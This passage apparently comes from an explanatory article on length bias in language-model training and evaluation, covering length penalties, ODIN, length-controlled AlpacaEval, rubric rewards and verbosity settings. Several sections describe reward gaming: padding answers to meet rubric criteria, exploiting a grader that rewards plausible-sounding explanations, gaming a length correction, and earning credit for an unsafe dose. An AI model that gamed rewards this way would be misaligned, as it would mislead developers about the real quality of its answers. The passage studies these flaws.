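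A penalty can also overshoot, because training amplifies it as strongly as it amplifies raters' preferences. In the earlier example, a 60 to 40 preference for the longer answer gave it a reward advantage of 0.405, and after training with β = 0.1 the model produced that answer 98 percent of the time. If the longer answer has 100 extra tokens, a penalty of α = 0.00405 per token cancels the advantage, and the model still produces each answer half the time, as it did before training. If α is twice as large, the model produces the shorter answer 98 percent of the time.

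Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, worked out how to apply the same penalty when there is no separate reward model. In direct preference optimization, the implied reward of an answer depends on g, the logarithm of how many times more probable the answer has become since training began. Their version of the loss is

> loss = −log σ(β × (g_chosen − g_rejected) + α × (length of chosen − length of rejected))

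With α = 0.01, a chosen answer starts with a margin of 1 if it is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, and −1 if it is 100 tokens shorter. At the start of training, the model therefore learns about 2.7 times as much from the comparison in which the shorter answer won.

Park and colleagues tested this penalty on a model with 2.8 billion parameters, using Anthropic's comparisons and comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. The answers raters preferred were barely longer than the ones they rejected (80 tokens versus 76 in Anthropic's data), but ordinary training still produced answers about twice as long as either. With the penalty, lengths stayed much closer to those of the starting model, and GPT-4's judgments of quality hardly changed.

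A developer can also limit length by raising β, which keeps the whole model closer to its starting point. Park and colleagues found that, at matching lengths, the length penalty with a low β improved the win rate over a high β by close to 20 percent on Anthropic's data and 15 percent on the summaries. Unlike the penalty, a high β also restrains good changes that have nothing to do with length.

The penalty didn't remove the bias toward longer answers. The implied reward had little or no correlation with length on the answers in the original comparisons, but length explained 30 to 46 percent of the variation in reward on answers that the trained models wrote, even for models trained with the penalty. The raters' comparisons probably included too few very long answers to teach the model that such answers weren't better.

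*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) proposes another change to this kind of training and reports that the change made answers 10 to 40 percent shorter and improved performance.

### Two rewards, one discarded

A developer can try to train the reward model to separate out the part of its score that comes from length, rather than guess how large a penalty to apply per token. In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave a reward model two outputs, one for quality and one for length. They trained the sum of the two to predict raters' choices, the length output to follow the token count as closely as possible, and the quality output to be uncorrelated with the token count. They then discarded the length output and used the quality output for reinforcement learning.

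The training data came from OpenAssistant's rankings. LAION had told its volunteers not to rank answers by length in itself, but the preferred answer was still the longer one in 66 percent of the test pairs.

| | Ordinary reward model | ODIN |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation of reward with length (Kendall's τ) | 0.422 | 0.008 |
| Accuracy overall | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| Accuracy when raters preferred the longer answer | 86.8% | 82.4% |
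| Accuracy when raters preferred the shorter answer | 39.3% | 45.4% |

The correlation almost disappeared, and accuracy fell by less than one point. But the last two rows imply that ODIN still scored the longer answer higher in about 73 percent of pairs, down from about 78 percent for the ordinary model. The correlation can be near zero despite this because it pools answers to different prompts. When raters preferred the shorter answer, ODIN still agreed with them less than half the time.

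Some of that remaining preference may be justified, since raters chose the longer answer two times out of three and presumably often had a reason. *ODIN* can't show how much, because its training method assumes that quality and length should be unrelated.

GPT-4 rated the language models trained with ODIN above those trained with an ordinary reward model at almost every answer length. Eight students who compared answers of similar average length also preferred ODIN's. A simple length penalty helped too, but less. The experiment used a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, and the students' guideline listed brevity as a criterion, so the size of the advantage may differ with other models or guidelines.

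### The same correction in evaluation

A developer who trains for concision and then evaluates with a judge that likes long answers will conclude that the training failed. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, corrected for this in AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with its own. Their regression resembles the one LMArena uses for style:

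> chance of winning = σ(model term + φ × length term + prompt term)

The length term grows with the difference in length but levels off, so once an answer is much longer than the baseline's, extra length adds little. After fitting the regression, the researchers set the length term to zero to estimate how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

The correction reversed some rankings. Before it, a version of Mistral fine-tuned by Snorkel won 34.9 percent of comparisons, and Claude 3 Opus, whose answers were about half as long, won 29.0 percent. After it, Snorkel's model had 30.0 percent and Claude had 40.4 percent.

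The correction also made the benchmark harder to game. When the researchers asked GPT-4 Turbo to be either concise or as detailed as possible, its original win rate ranged from 22.9 to 64.3 percent, but its corrected rate ranged only from 41.9 to 51.6 percent. Agreement with LMArena's ranking rose from 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 means the same order. This improvement shows that GPT-4 had favored longer answers more than LMArena's voters did, but the corrected benchmark may still be biased because those voters have their own taste for length.

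A correction for length can itself be exploited. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and left intact those that were clearly better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression attributed the losses to shortness, which raised the estimated win rate from 3.7 to 25.9 percent. Limiting the weight the regression gave to length lowered the estimate only to 12.2 percent.

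### Rubrics as rewards

With a rubric, a developer can specify for each prompt what an explanation should contain instead of setting a price on length in general. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turn the list of criteria into a reward:

> reward = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all criteria

They gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Applied to the shirt rubric suggested earlier, these weights would give the following rewards:

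| Answer | States $68 (1.0) | Shows a calculation (0.7) | Two sentences at most (0.3) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | Yes | No | Yes | 0.65 |
| One-line answer | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.00 |
| Six-step answer | Yes | Yes | No | 0.85 |
| Long answer | Yes | Yes | No | 0.85 |

The long answer scores as well as the six-step one and better than the bare one. Gunjal and colleagues also use "pitfall" criteria, with a weight of 0.9, for faults the answer should avoid. If the rubric included a pitfall criterion against small talk, the rewards would become 0.76, 1.00, 0.90 and 0.59, and the long answer would rank last.

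In the experiments, language models wrote the rubrics, usually from a reference answer, with an average of 7.5 criteria per prompt. A 7-billion-parameter model then wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o mini graded them. Grading each criterion separately would take about 120 checks per prompt. The researchers also tried showing GPT-4o mini the whole rubric and asking it to rate each answer from 1 to 10, which takes 16 judgements per prompt and gave the best results overall.

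The researchers tested the medical models on HealthBench, which Arora, Wei and colleagues released in 2025. It contains 5,000 clinical conversations and about 48,000 criteria written by clinicians. In one experiment, they held back 1,000 of the conversations for testing and trained on others, varying what the grader could see.

| What the grader saw besides the prompt and answer | HealthBench score after training |
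|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |

Rubrics helped, but a reference answer alone achieved about two-thirds of the gain. Gunjal and colleagues describe even their weakest rubric method as far ahead of the reference-answer method, but the difference in their results was 0.3 points. Supervised fine-tuning on expert answers scored 20.4 percent, lower than any of these methods.

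A fixed list of general criteria, such as "response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each prompt. This is consistent with the problem with a fixed penalty per token, since a reply length that suits one prompt may be too short for another. However, the experiment didn't test the concision criterion by itself.

Rubrics can also supplement a program that checks only the final answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work in which criteria penalise spurious steps in mathematics that a final-answer check would accept. Such a criterion could catch the shirt solution whose two errors cancel out.

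### Earning points without a better answer

One of the rubrics that Gunjal and colleagues publish is for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe metabolic acidosis in the first four hours. According to the reference answer, the standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but a doctor should start with about 150 because correcting the acidosis too quickly is dangerous.

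The rubric gives credit for applying the formula and again for setting out the same calculation step by step. It also gives credit for using the patient's measurements and for interpreting one of them. Under the weights used in training, an answer that did all this but recommended the full 780 would earn about half the available reward, while an answer that gave only the correct dose would earn about a fifth. The rubric has no way to make the other points depend on a safe dose.

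Rubrics can also encourage longer answers again. When most criteria reward including something and none penalises excess, a model can raise its expected reward by adding a sentence for every criterion it might face. Pitfalls could discourage this, but removing them from the rubrics left the HealthBench score at 37.2 percent. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that language models are poor at anticipating which mistakes to penalise. Removing the importance labels raised the score slightly, to 38.8 percent, so weighting the criteria hadn't helped either.

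The grader is another weak point. In the main experiment, GPT-4o mini supplied the rewards during training and also scored the HealthBench answers afterwards. If it rewards sentences that only sound like an explanation, a model can learn to write them and then score higher on HealthBench because of the same mistake. The best rubric method beat direct ratings by up to 31 percent on HealthBench, in relative terms, but by only 7 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The smaller gain is better evidence of real improvement, because multiple-choice answers aren't graded on style.

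### Rubrics against comparisons

*JUDGMENTBENCH*, the legal study that reversed the lengths of answers, mainly tested rubrics. Yang and colleagues had the same lawyers compare pairs of answers for some tasks and, for others, score each answer with a rubric that legal experts had written for that task.

| | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Single judgements that favoured the higher quality level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
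| Average rank correlation with the intended order, by task | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per evaluation | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

The second row exaggerates the difference between individual judgements. Each task has only three quality levels and about 17 judgements of every pair, so pooling them turns a modest majority into a nearly perfect ranking.

On about three-quarters of the criteria, answers from different levels earned the same number of points. The levels differed in qualities such as analytical depth and nuance, which are hard to put on a checklist. The rubrics also deducted points for invented or irrelevant material. Ignoring those deductions made little difference to the lawyers' results but substantially improved GPT-5.4's, because the model's deductions had been cancelling out the extra points that better answers earned.

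Length complicates the comparison, because about two-thirds of the lawyers' advantage over chance was associated with it. The remaining 7.0 points have an uncertainty range of about 1 to 11.5, and the rubrics' 4.2 points above chance lie well within it. The lawyers may have recognised quality better when they compared answers, or the rubrics may have been less sensitive to length. Yang and colleagues didn't score the lengthened answers with the rubrics, which would be needed to find out.

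They also didn't train any models. Gunjal and colleagues did, but they compared rubrics with ratings from a language model, not with a reward model trained on human comparisons. So neither study shows which kind of label produces better answers after training. A practical advantage of rubrics is that a developer can see which criterion an answer failed and correct it.

### Letting the user choose

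Raters lacked the user's knowledge of who is asking, and none of these changes supplies it. Since releasing GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI has let developers set verbosity separately from reasoning effort, so a school app and a calculator app can use the same model, with the school app requesting fuller answers.

Developers can use scores like HelpSteer's to train a model with adjustable verbosity. They add the verbosity score to the prompt of each demonstration, so the model learns what an answer scored 1 or 4 looks like and users can later request either. This works only to the extent that raters agree on what the scores mean, and HelpSteer's raters agreed much less about verbosity than about helpfulness.

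A reasoning-effort setting controls how much hidden reasoning a model does before it replies. In YapBench's tests, switching reasoning off often barely changed the length of the reply, so a user who chooses low effort to get a shorter answer may get one that is about as long but less carefully checked.

Adjusting effort to difficulty makes sense because extra reasoning improves accuracy much more on hard problems. In the figures that Chen, Xu and colleagues collected, DeepSeek-R1 used about 45,000 more tokens than Llama for each additional correct answer on elementary-school problems, and about 10,000 more on competition problems. The two models differ in more than their reasoning, so these figures are only rough estimates of how many extra reasoning tokens each additional correct answer takes. An automatic setting also has to predict where extra reasoning will help, which difficulty alone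 doesn't determine.

### Whether brevity costs accuracy

Wang and colleagues asked their models and several others how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", a popular informal test in 2024. Only the REINFORCE model was right. It opened with "A sweet question!", numbered all ten letters and counted three. The others, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, said two. Claude explained where the letters were only after giving its answer, so the explanation could not affect the count.

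This is one prompt, and current models are much better at such tasks, but it shows that a penalty per token doesn't distinguish useful text from filler. It would discourage both the greeting, which could have been removed without harm, and the numbered letters, without which the answer might well have been two.

Instructions to be brief have a cost in quality, at least in a judge's opinion. Dubois and colleagues asked models to be as concise as possible while still giving all the necessary information. These are the win rates after the correction for length:

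| Model | Normal answers | Concise answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.0% | 41.9% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 30.2% | 21.6% |
| Claude 2.1 | 25.3% | 18.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 23.7% | 23.0% |

Three of the four lost 7 to 9 points. The concise answers may have left out something useful, or the correction may not have removed all of GPT-4's bias toward longer answers. The figures don't measure accuracy, since a correct answer can lose to a more detailed one.

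Where researchers measured performance on tasks with right answers, moderate pressure for brevity did little harm. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* reports that answers got shorter and that reasoning in particular improved. Models trained with ODIN kept their scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning, but their answers were no shorter than the starting model's, so this shows only that keeping answers from getting longer was safe. Chiang and Lee found that allowing Llama 2 to skip steps made it more accurate on trivial questions.

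Shortening replies is riskiest when a model has no hidden reasoning and the problem takes several steps, as in Cobbe and colleagues' experiment with GPT-3. A reasoning model can do those steps in its hidden reasoning, so a developer can shorten its replies with less risk, as long as the length penalty applies only to the reply.

Intern-S2-Preview's training pushed the model to shorten its reasoning too, but only on questions it already answered reliably. A model trained this way can learn to stop after one calculation on the shirt question without learning to skip steps on problems it still gets wrong.
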